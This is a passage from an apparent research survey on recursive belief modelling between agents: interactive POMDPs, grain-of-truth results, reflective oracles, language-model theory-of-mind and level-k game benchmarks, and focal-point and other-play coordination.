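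Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* describes the *interactive particle filter*, which reduces computation by tracking a random sample of interactive states instead of all of them. It also samples the beliefs inside each model, level by level. This makes beliefs easier to track, but the agent still has to find a good plan among an enormous number of possible ones.

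Other methods avoid nested models. Babichenko's noise state replaces them with beliefs about past shocks, and two training methods, other-play and off-belief learning, are meant to produce agents that don't need long chains of beliefs.

### What a depth limit costs

Like a player in the cognitive hierarchy, a level-*k* agent has no model of an agent at its own level or deeper. More evidence doesn't solve this, because updating only shifts probability among the models the agent already has. If they are all wrong, it ends up trusting the one that fits best.

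In the project example, A is a level-1 agent and assumes that B pays no attention to A. Suppose B is also watching A, and holds back because it doubts that A will join. A will conclude that B is cautious or has had a bad report, since none of A's models has B holding back because of A. A cannot represent B's doubt, which is the kind that kept both agents out in the original joining example. The adaptive theory-of-mind agent of Mu and colleagues has a similar limit, because it chooses among models of only three orders.

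Adding another level of modeling raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that an agent with no limit would have to model the other agent's model of itself, which leads to the same kind of self-reference that makes some mathematical questions undecidable.

An agent that models beliefs more deeply than its partner can exploit the gaps in the partner's models if their interests conflict, but it usually gains nothing by misleading a partner that shares its goal.

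### Noticing an opponent that fits no model

An agent that can't model an opponent who reasons at more levels than it does may still notice that something is wrong. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) extends the interactive POMDP with an alarm that goes off when the opponent's behaviour fits none of the agent's models.

They first show how a deeper agent can exploit a shallower one. In each of 12 rounds, a sender divides one unit of money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, neither gets anything. The receiver believes the sender either makes random offers or wants to keep at least a certain share. The receiver gains by rejecting low offers from a sender that wants a certain share, since that sender will then offer more. A random sender doesn't respond to rejection, so the receiver does best to accept whatever it offers.

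A deeper sender knows all this and pretends to be random. It opens with a generous offer, which a sender that wants to keep a certain share would almost never make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random, and the sender then makes low offers for the rest of the game. These offers don't change the receiver's mind, because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as any other. The deeper sender keeps between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expects.

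Each low offer is plausible on its own, but a long run of them is not. The alarm therefore runs two tests on the whole sequence:

- **Is the pattern typical?** For a random sender, the receiver compares how often each offer has appeared with how often it should have. For a sender whose offers depend on earlier rounds, the receiver simulates many sequences and compresses them with the file-compression program gzip. If the real sequence compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones, it is probably too repetitive or too irregular for that model.
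- **Is the total reward typical?** The receiver simulates how much it would have earned by now under each model and checks whether its actual earnings fall within the usual range.

The receiver permanently rules out any model that fails either test. Once no models are left, it stops relying on its beliefs and rejects every further offer, even though this costs it money too. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, it instead plays as if the opponent will do it as much harm as possible.

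#### Results and limits

The deeper sender can simulate the alarm and knows what will set it off, so the alarm works mainly as a deterrent. The sender still pretends to be random, but to be convincing it has to make offers that are more varied and fairer overall. At one setting, the ratio of the sender's total earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Alon and colleagues report similar results for a game with strictly opposed interests.

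But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily leave the receiver better off. Against one type of deceptive sender, some alarm settings hardly reduced the receiver's reward, but others cut it by more than half compared with having no alarm. Another type, which insisted on keeping half the money, refused to make acceptable offers unless the alarm was lenient.

False alarms are also a serious problem. At the setting that reduced the ratio by over 40%, the reward test accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the simulated totals. A truly random sender would therefore fail any single check about 60% of the time, and one failure permanently rules out the random model. In the simulations, strict settings ended the game with honest random senders, and no setting was best against every kind of sender.

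The alarm also doesn't show why the models failed. The receiver assumes it faces a deeper opponent, but it may have started with wrong beliefs about an ordinary one. It may even refuse to deal with a partner that is more generous than expected. In a coordination problem, refusing to take part is itself the failure, so exploring and building a new model might be a better response. Alon and colleagues mention this option but didn't test it.

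### Can agents learn to predict each other?

Agents might avoid the depth limit by learning each other's strategies directly, without working out the beliefs behind them. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, has beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response. If both players' beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning each assigns positive probability to the strategy the other is actually using, they eventually predict each other accurately and play a Nash equilibrium.

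The probability can be tiny. Suppose an opponent follows a fixed rule, and a player gives that rule a probability of 1 in 1,000. Whenever the player gives the opponent's actual move a probability of one half or less, the update at least doubles the probability of the true rule. A tenth doubling would take that probability above 1, so this can happen at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

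Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Two agents can each correctly predict that the other will stay out of a good project, and both staying out every time is also a Nash equilibrium.

#### Why a grain of truth is hard to get

The condition may be harder to meet than it looks. John Nachbar argued in 1997 that giving some probability to every strategy a player can think of may not be enough, because the opponent's real strategy is a best response to the opponent's own beliefs, which may make it more complicated than any of those strategies.

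*Matching pennies*, in which two players each show heads or tails, is a simple example. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose each player has a list of fixed rules that the other might be following, and each player's own rule is on the other's list. Both then learn to predict each other. But a player who can predict the other wins every round, and they can't both win, so at least one player must be following a rule that is missing from the other's list. Adding the missing rule may not help, because the longer list changes its owner's forecasts and best response, and the new best response may be missing from the other player's list.

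Nachbar's general result is roughly that, in many repeated games, if players consider similar and reasonably varied sets of strategies and could learn to predict any strategy in them, their own best responses fall outside those sets.

Players who choose at random can avoid the contradiction in matching pennies. If both show heads half the time, each can predict the other's probabilities and neither can exploit them. But Foster and Young (2001) show in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* that this solution fails when players don't know each other's payoffs.

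Suppose A gets 1.1 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. A is willing to choose at random only if it thinks B will show heads with probability 1/2.1, or about 0.476. B doesn't know A's payoff for heads is 1.1, so it would show heads with that probability only by luck. If A instead expects heads with probability 0.48, its expected payoff is 0.528 for heads and 0.52 for tails, so it will show heads for certain. If B has learned to predict A, it will foresee this and show tails for certain to avoid a match, which makes A's forecast badly wrong.

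Foster and Young prove that in some games, no learning rule lets perfectly rational players predict each other even approximately. Players can't observe each other without acting, and each action gives the other player a reason to change its behaviour. As a result, the share of rounds in which their forecasts are substantially wrong doesn't shrink towards zero, however long they play.

The result requires perfectly rational players, which is why A switches completely to heads for a gain of 0.008. A player that ignored such small gains could keep choosing at random. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who are only almost rational. They test their hypotheses about opponents against recent play, replace those that fail, and choose approximately best responses. The result also applies only to some games, and impossibility results like it are more worrying for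 rivals than for partners. In matching pennies, a player that foresees the other's move uses it against them. In a coordination game, a player that correctly expects the other to join has a reason to join too, which confirms the other's forecast.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Nachbar's problem would disappear if some set of strategies contained the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Ordinary computer programs don't form such a set. An agent that considers every possible program needs more computing power than any program has, so it isn't one of the programs it considers.

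Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano addressed this problem in 2015 with a hypothetical device called a *reflective oracle*. A program can query it on whether a given program, which may also use the oracle, will output 1 with probability greater than *q*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *q* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *q*, the oracle may answer at random.

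A program can query an oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never outputs 1, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The rules allow a random answer at that threshold, so there is no contradiction.

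In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein use such oracles to give agents a grain of truth. Their agents consider every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce. An agent chooses its best action by comparing expected payoffs, which the oracle can do, so the agent is itself a program with access to the oracle. The environments it considers therefore include ones that contain other agents like itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that every such agent has a grain of truth even when the others are just as powerful.

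This is consistent with Foster and Young, whose conclusion is about players who learn only from one another's observed actions. In the pennies example, B could not know which probability would keep A indifferent. An oracle can supply that probability because its answers must be consistent with both players' programs, so it provides the coordination that the players couldn't achieve by watching each other.

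A later version of the work, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), describes these strategies as limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer but may never be able to tell that it has settled. The construction proves that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but real machines can only approximate it.

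### Agents that predict themselves

All the agents described so far treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop this separation. Their *embedded* agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions as well as what they will observe.

An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what others will do. Two copies of the same program will probably act the same way in the same situation, so a copy that is about to cooperate has reason to expect the other to cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues' agents act on this evidence, in line with *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would give the agent most reason to expect a good outcome. The rival view, *causal decision theory*, considers only an action's effects,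 not what it reveals about other agents.

In the joining example, suppose A thinks that B will make the same choice as A with probability *s*. An evidential reasoner values joining at 10*s*, so it joins whenever *s* is above 0.6. It doesn't need to know whether B is doubtful, or what B thinks A thinks. A causal reasoner objects that A's choice can't affect B's, and that if B is going to stay out, joining gets A nothing. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoner is right.

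Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth come close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, including those about how similar the others are to it. To provide the grain of truth, they combine reflective oracles with starting beliefs that favour simple universes. The agents can then predict one another consistently without any limit on depth. The theory is impractical because the oracle is, though they note that today's large AI models are also trained to predict both actions and observations.

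These starting beliefs also make the agents expect others to resemble them, since it takes less information to describe two copies of one program than two different programs. This expectation is reasonable when agents share a design, but otherwise it may be a form of projection, the error that researchers suspect in the New Zealand managers. Experience may not correct the error, because if A wrongly believes that B will stay out even when A joins, A never joins and so never discovers that the belief is wrong.

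## How well language models infer what others believe and expect

The algorithms described so far begin with an explicit list of ways the other agent might think. A large language model, a program trained to predict text, has no such list, so when acting as an agent it has to infer what its partner believes from a description or a record of past moves. Mu and colleagues avoided this problem by building each agent's order of reasoning into the program around it.

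Researchers have tested whether language models can track who believes what in a story, find the best reply to an opponent whose depth of reasoning they know, and infer that depth from the opponent's moves. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. An agent that meets a stranger usually needs to do the third, and tests of that ability are the hardest to interpret.

### Tracking beliefs in a story

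Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend *theory of mind*. They often test it with a short story and a question such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" Street and colleagues (2026) claim in their paper's title that *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, which ask about several people's thoughts, each nested inside another's.

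*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many questions about nested beliefs are easier than they look. One example is "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched the cake's last move together, and know that the others watched, the answer is where the cake went.

They therefore measure a question's *effective order*. They start with only the first person in the question and add the others one at a time, asking where Amy thinks the cake is, then where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on. For each of these questions, they find the latest event that settles the answer. The effective order is the number of different events they find, which is 1 if everyone watched the last move together.

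Now suppose everyone sees the cake go into the cupboard. Dan, Carol and Ben then leave one after another, and each time, those who remain move the cake.

| Event | Who sees it | Where the cake goes | Question it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | Cupboard | Where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is |
| 2 | Amy, Ben, Carol | Fridge | Where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks it is |
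| 3 | Amy, Ben | Oven | Where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is |
| 4 | Amy | Tin | Where Amy thinks it is |

The question about all four people now has an effective order of 4, and the answer is the cupboard. An effective order of 4 still doesn't rule out every shortcut. If Amy had put the cake back in the cupboard at the end, someone who knew only where the cake really was would also have answered correctly.

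You et al. applied this measure to existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In Hi-ToM, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions (2.5%) had an effective order of 4, while 89 had an effective order of 1 or 2. In 85% of them, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real final location. Two other benchmarks, ToMi and ExploreToM, go up to second-order questions, but only 36% of those in ToMi and 7% of those in ExploreToM needed two events.

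The benchmark that Street and colleagues used has 70 true-or-false statements about the minds of people in seven stories. Its levels run from two to six, counting the person answering as one of the minds. At the top level, the average effective order was only 2. Some statements repeated a nested belief that the story had already stated. This part of the audit is less certain, because a language model identified the relevant events and the statements also involve desires and emotions. Models may well have matched adults on this test, but the result doesn't show that either can keep four or five perspectives apart.

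#### Questions that need every event

You et al. then wrote their own benchmark, in which answering a question that names *k* people always requires *k* different events. It has 1,000 questions about 100 interactions, each written both as prose and as dialogue. The characters sometimes lie, misread what they see, or learn only later what someone else knew. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the number of people named.

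| | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

You et al. call a question about one person's belief first-order, though answering it takes a second-order forecast as this report uses the term. The models made mistakes even on these questions.

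The human scores come from a pilot with 20 people and three stories. The comparison with models is unfair to people, who could not reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the full text. The pilot still supports the audit, because people correctly answered 42% of fourth-order questions that had a shortcut, compared with 7% of those that needed every event.

The models' scores also depend heavily on how they answer. The table covers direct answers. When the models used extended thinking, writing out their reasoning before answering, they averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order ones. Answer options also helped, but mainly for Claude Opus 5.5. Its accuracy on the prose questions rose from 35% to 89% when it could choose from seven options, while GPT-6 Sol's stayed at about 55%. Options allow some answering by elimination, but a jump that large suggests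 that Claude could do much more than its open-ended answers showed. The 20% average is therefore a poor estimate of the best these models can achieve.

To find out what goes wrong, You and colleagues examined direct answers from two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a question with fewer levels of belief. In the cake story, such an answer would be "fridge", where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is.

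The researchers then blocked each model's access to one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event made that answer far less likely. When it had answered a shorter question instead, hiding that paragraph made almost no difference, and hiding the paragraph that settled the shorter question usually had the largest effect. In those cases, the models seem to have stopped partway along the chain of people rather than misread the event at the end of it.

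#### Keeping beliefs in a separate record

Language models do much better when a separate program follows the chain of beliefs (You et al.). In the HopTrace method, the model reads the story once and writes a chronological list of records. Each record gives an object's location, who saw it there, who knew that they had seen it, and whose own belief changed. An ordinary program then answers the questions from this list.

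To find where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is, the program in the cake story would search backwards for the latest event that includes all three people. Events 4 and 3 don't include Carol, so it stops at event 2 and returns "fridge". For a question that also includes Dan, it starts again from the end of the list instead of continuing from event 2. This matters when people secretly watch one another, because the right event for a longer chain of beliefs may then come later than the one for a shorter chain.

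On the prose stories, HopTrace answered 70% of fourth-order questions and 81% of fifth-order questions correctly, while the best of three prompting methods averaged 48% and 43%. With extended thinking, the record raised fourth-order accuracy from 60.5% to 83.2%.

The records have to include more than who was present. If Ben secretly watches Amy move the cake, Ben knows what Amy believes, but Amy doesn't know that he knows. Reducing each record to a plain list of people lowered average accuracy by 23.5 percentage points. When the language model did the searching instead of the program, accuracy fell by 20.4 points on average. Most of that drop came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, while the other two models could follow the rules nearly as well as the program.

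The program made no mistakes on a set of 90 questions for which the researchers supplied correct records. This was expected, because the program applies the same rules that define the benchmark's right answers, but it implies that the remaining errors on those questions came from how the models turned stories into records. On Hi-ToM, a benchmark by other researchers, HopTrace averaged 85%, compared with 73% for asking models to reason step by step.

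These records contain only definite beliefs, such as that the cake is in the fridge. Unlike an interactive POMDP, they can't represent degrees of confidence, which determined the outcome in the joining example.

### Replying to an opponent of known depth

In a game, an agent has to work out what its opponent thinks and also choose an action. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested how many steps of level-k reasoning a language model can carry out when it knows how deeply its opponent reasons.

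Standard games are poor tests of this because they probably appear in models' training data and because different depths of reasoning often lead to the same choice. In the A-or-B game, for example, order-0 and order-2 agents both switch, so their moves don't distinguish them. Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed one new game and adapted three existing ones so that nearly every depth up to 10 has its own best choice.

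| Game | Rules | Choices from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | Ask for 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent, or 8 for being exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid, win or lose. The higher bid wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6 | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
| Demand game | Demand 1 to 20. If the demands total 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower demand gets 80% of itself and the higher gets nothing, or both get nothing if they are equal | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |
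| Ring game | Five players choose 1 to 20 and receive it, plus 10 for being 3 below the left neighbour and 3 for being 7 above the right one | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the right choice was at a depth of 1 to 10. In one version, the prompt described the opponent's level. In another, the prompt omitted this description, but the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range across the four models.

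| Game | Depth stated: exact | Depth stated: within one level | Depth inferred: exact | Depth inferred: within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 96–100% | 81–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 96–100% | 10–18% | 78–90% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 89–94% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 81–98% | 55–66% | 56–71% |

When the prompt stated the opponent's depth, three of the models usually chose exactly the right number. Sonnet had all the lowest scores in that column. At greater depths it tended to stop one level short, although its written reasoning shows that it worked out each step it took correctly. The prompt described levels 0 to 3 in words and named higher levels by number, so the change in wording may have contributed to this error as well as the depth.

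A choice only one level away from the right one can still earn much less. If an opponent in the modified 11–20 game asks for 60, the best reply is 58, which earns 82 with the bonus. A model that stops one level short asks for 60 and gets only 60, less than the 70 it could have had without any reasoning.

A model could also score high without working through every level. In three of the games, the right choice changes by the same amount at almost every level, so a model could work out one step and repeat it. In the ring game, repeatedly subtracting 3 gives the wrong answer at the fourth step, where the right choice jumps from 11 to 18. Three of the models still chose exactly the right number there in 71% to 87% of trials, so they apparently worked out the replies. Most people in comparable experiments stop after two or three steps.

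### Inferring depth from past moves

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that performance falls sharply and unevenly when models have to infer the opponent's depth. The exact scores seem to support this, but they depend on a questionable definition of the right answer.

The past moves came from simulated opponents that were more likely to choose a move the higher its payoff, so they chose their best reply most often but not always. Zhang and Sarkar counted only the best reply to the opponent's most likely move as correct, but another choice may have a higher average payoff if the opponent is unpredictable.

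Under Zhang and Sarkar's formula, at the least random of their three settings, a level-1 opponent in the demand game demands 19 about 41% of the time and usually a little less otherwise. The demand counted as correct, 18, earns 14.4 when the opponent demands 19 and almost always nothing when the opponent demands 18 or less, for an average of about 5.9. A demand of 15 earns about 10.5 on average. A model that understood this opponent perfectly and chose the most profitable demand would therefore have scored zero.

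The auction has a milder version of this problem. A level-1 opponent usually bids 1, so the answer scored as correct is 2. But the opponent sometimes bids 2 or 3, so a bid of 3 earns a higher average profit, about 8.1 instead of 7.4. This may be why the models were rarely exactly right in the auction but usually within one level.

In the modified 11–20 game, the models did best at depths 2 to 9, where the answer scored as correct is also the most profitable. At depth 10, they asked for 70 instead of the scored answer of 50 in 64 of 80 trials, even though their written reasoning had identified the opponent's level almost exactly. Asking for 70 was sensible because it guarantees 70, while asking for 50 would earn about 68 on average, but Zhang and Sarkar describe the choice as falling back on level 0.

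The low scores in the auction and the demand game are therefore not good evidence that models fail to infer depth, but they don't show that models succeeded either, because a model could also have missed the scored answer through ordinary mistakes. A better test would measure what each choice earns against the actual mix of moves.

Zhang and Sarkar also looked for written reasoning in which a model considered what the opponent expected *it* to do. Models chose the scored answer more often in trials with such reasoning. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, chose it in 21% of those trials and 10% of the others. The reasoning may not have caused this difference, since models may be more likely to write about an opponent's expectations when the opponent's past moves have a clear pattern.

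### Reasoning or extrapolation

Past moves can also help an agent that doesn't think about other minds, because it can notice a pattern and assume it will continue. In *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether GPT-5, released in 2025, was reasoning about other minds or extending a pattern.

GPT-5 played all 50 agents in a group. In each of six rounds, every agent saw a cost *p* and decided whether to join a project. Staying out paid nothing, while joining paid

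θᵢ + β*N* − *p*

Here θᵢ is the agent's private value, between 0 and 49, and *N* is the number of agents who join. If all agents expect one more participant, about β more of them will join, so β corresponds to *r*, the weight on others' actions. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.25 or 0.75.

At each cost, the game has a single equilibrium number of participants, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. The researchers used six costs, with equilibria from 0 to 50 participants, and varied only their order. Costs rose steadily, fell steadily, or jumped between high and low, with the jumps getting smaller (*converging*) or larger (*diverging*). Agents saw no history, the last three rounds, or the last six.

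The table shows how far participation typically was from equilibrium, in number of agents.

| Order of costs | β = 0.25, no history | β = 0.25, three rounds of history | β = 0.75, three rounds of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| Converging | 15.9 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Diverging | 17.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |

When β was 0.75, history helped a lot if costs followed a rising or falling trend. Three rounds of history reduced the distance from 11.1 to 5.6 for rising costs and from 17.2 to 6.4 for falling ones. With converging costs, the distance fell only from 18.7 to 14.2, and a longer history brought it to 13.9. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 mostly extrapolates and that the benefits of history largely vanish without a regular pattern.

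That explanation is too strong. The diverging order has no trend either, yet history reduced the distance from 17.2 to 3.3 at the lower β, a bigger drop than for rising or falling costs. Results from a second model, Qwen3-Plus, fit the explanation even less well. At the same β, three rounds of history made its results slightly worse when costs fell steadily but better when they diverged.

The scores without history are also puzzling. Agents that see no earlier rounds shouldn't be affected by the order of the costs, yet the distance for the same six costs ranged from about 6 to 17. Liu and colleagues don't explain this, so it is hard to know how much of the difference between orders comes from the history.

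#### Is distance from equilibrium a fair test?

An equilibrium action is only guaranteed to be best if the others play the equilibrium too. In the guessing game, for example, the equilibrium guess is 0, which loses against ordinary people. Liu and colleagues' assumption that agents closer to equilibrium are reasoning more deeply therefore may not hold.

The same thing can happen here. When β is 0.75 and the cost is 44.99, the equilibrium has 20 participants, and an agent with a private value of 25 should stay out. Suppose the others are too optimistic and the agent correctly predicts that 30 will join, including itself. Its payoff from joining is then 25 + 0.75 × 30 − 44.99, or about 2.5, so it should join. Its decision counts as a departure from equilibrium, although it forecast the others correctly and chose the best reply.

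Even without history, GPT-5's agents tended to overestimate participation at high costs and underestimate it at low ones. An agent that knew this about the others would have a good reason to depart from equilibrium, and it could learn this from earlier rounds. An agent that uses history may therefore also be reasoning about other agents. An agent could also get close to equilibrium without considering anyone's beliefs, by fitting a line to past costs and participation.

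The distance can also be greater at the higher β even when agents reason equally well. If all agents' forecasts are wrong by the same amount, participation moves about three times as far when β is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. A more informative test would compare each agent's forecast with the number who actually joined, then check whether its decision was the best one given that forecast. This would separate errors in predicting others from errors in responding to the prediction.

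### Stating a belief and using it

Models can also fail to use what they have correctly inferred about someone. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compares how well models recognise a person's state of mind with how well they predict what that person will do.

Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. Does she know the milk is sour, and will she buy it? The SimpleToM benchmark pairs questions like these. The small model Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about states of mind, but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The model must have favoured the wrong answer, probably by predicting what someone who knew all the facts would do.

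Reminding the model of the person's state of mind raised its accuracy on the behaviour questions to 63.2%. Without the reminder, it often had the relevant information but did not use it. A worked example from a similar story raised accuracy on the behaviour questions to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on judging people's actions from 26.2% to 14.0%.

On another benchmark, the gap between stating and using a belief was much smaller, at most 8.5 percentage points. On a third, one model did better when it had to apply what it knew. All three models in the study were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable models.

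The models that Zhang and Sarkar tested mostly did use the beliefs they stated. When the prompt gave the opponent's depth, the models' choices nearly always matched the move they said they expected from the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar could check this only when both the belief and the choice corresponded to a clear level, so the agreement is probably overstated. They had also told the models to think step by step, so a model usually wrote down its belief shortly before choosing. That may have helped much as the reminder did for Llama.

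### People or programs as opponents

As in the guessing game, how deeply an agent should reason depends on who it is dealing with. A language model may deal with people in one conversation and other language models in the next, so it would need to adjust how deeply it reasons.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models guessed about 18 on average in guessing games like this, while people guessed about 37. If the target is two-thirds of the average, it would be about 25 among those people and 12 among models that all guess 18, so a guess of 18 is too low against the people and too high against the models. We can't tell from the average alone whether the models misjudged people or expected to face opponents like themselves.

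Teo suspects that models adjust very little. In a repeated game where four players can contribute to a shared pot, people usually start by giving about half of what they have and give less as the rounds go by. Qwen 2.5 models kept their contributions steady or raised them. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't cut their contributions when the prompt identified the last round, even though there was no future cooperation left to protect.

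This is weak evidence about models in general, because it comes from a working draft about one older model family, and Teo also cites a test of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the last round. Zhang and Sarkar's models clearly changed their choices when the prompt stated a different reasoning level for the opponent. But "you are playing against people" doesn't state a level, so a model would need its own estimate of how deeply people usually reason.

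An experimenter could test this directly by keeping the rules of the guessing game fixed and telling the model that it faces people in some runs and copies of itself in others. The experimenter would then compare the model's guesses with two-thirds of each group's actual average. Different guesses for the two groups wouldn't be enough to show that the model had predicted either one accurately, because it could lower its guess whenever the prompt mentions AI and still misjudge both.

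## Coordinating without a long chain of forecasts

A language model may be able to coordinate with a partner without knowing how deeply that partner reasons. If both can see something that points to the same choice, they can follow it without working out what each thinks the other thinks. Shortcuts like this depend on something the agents already have in common. People routinely use landmarks, habits and announcements this way, and researchers have designed training rules that give artificial agents similar shortcuts.

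### Options that stand out

Thomas Schelling asked a group of students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. The terminal's only advantage over a library, say, is that it is well known as a meeting place, so each student could expect the stranger to think of it too. An option that stands out in this way is a *focal point*.

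Agents in a matching game who start their reasoning from the same option will all choose it, no matter how deeply they reason. A focal point gives them that common option to start from.

Focal points help most when there are many options. In another of Schelling's informal experiments, two people won if they named the same side of a coin. Sixteen of the 22 people in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other chose heads, so a random pair would match about 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from tossing coins. He also asked three people to put the letters A, B and C in the same order. At least three-quarters of the people in each role wrote ABC, so a random trio would have a 55% chance of agreeing on that order, compared with a 1 in 36 chance of agreeing on any order if all three chose at random.

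Agents who rely on a focal point must recognise the same options and have a similar sense of what stands out. A visitor who has never heard of Grand Central won't go there. Some focal points require less shared background. If three squares are blue and one is red, anyone who can see the colours can pick the odd one out.

### Habits and announcements

Past behaviour can also single out an option. In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis defined a *convention* as, roughly, a regular way of behaving when people keep meeting the same coordination problem, where everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. Lewis added that all this must be common knowledge. For example, when a telephone call drops, both people want exactly one of them to call back. If the custom is for the original caller to do it, the caller dials and the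 other person waits.

The opposite custom would work just as well, but nobody gains by being the only one to depart from the existing one. Agents can use a convention only if they have learned the same custom and think it applies to the present case. Opposite customs are worse than none, because two people who follow them will both dial or both wait every time, whereas two people who tossed coins would get through half the time.

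When there is no obvious option and no custom, somebody can make an announcement. If an announcer in a department store tells a separated couple over the loudspeaker to meet on the second floor, both know where to go and both know that the other has heard. Private confirmations can't achieve this, as the electronic mail game showed. The couple need a common language, a channel that reaches both, good reason to think the other is listening, and trust in the announcer.

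In the joining example, staying out is still an equilibrium after an announcement that the project is good. If the announcement is "Everyone joins on Monday," the agents also learn what to expect from each other.

### Training for a partner you have never met

Two separately built programs may share no conventions and have no way to communicate. Researchers call coordinating under these conditions *zero-shot coordination*. The designers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on what to do in a particular game.

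The usual method is *self-play*, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a ten-lever game to show why this fails with separately trained partners. Two players each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine and always scores 1 with its copy, but a separately trained agent will probably settle on a different one.

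*Other-play* changes how the agents practise:

1. The designer lists the game's *symmetries*, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. Here, these are all the ways of reshuffling the nine equal levers.
2. Before each practice game, the training program gives each player its own random relabelling. One player's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7.
3. The agents play, and the program adjusts their strategy to increase the reward they share.
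4. The program repeats this many times, so that only strategies that work under mismatched labels survive.

In symbols, other-play selects the strategy π that maximises the average of *J*(π, φ(π)), where *J* is the expected reward and φ runs over all the relabellings. Pulling one of the nine equal levers now matches the partner's choice only one time in nine, so it earns 0.11 on average. Pulling the odd lever always matches and earns 0.9. Like the red square, the odd lever is a focal point that doesn't depend on names.

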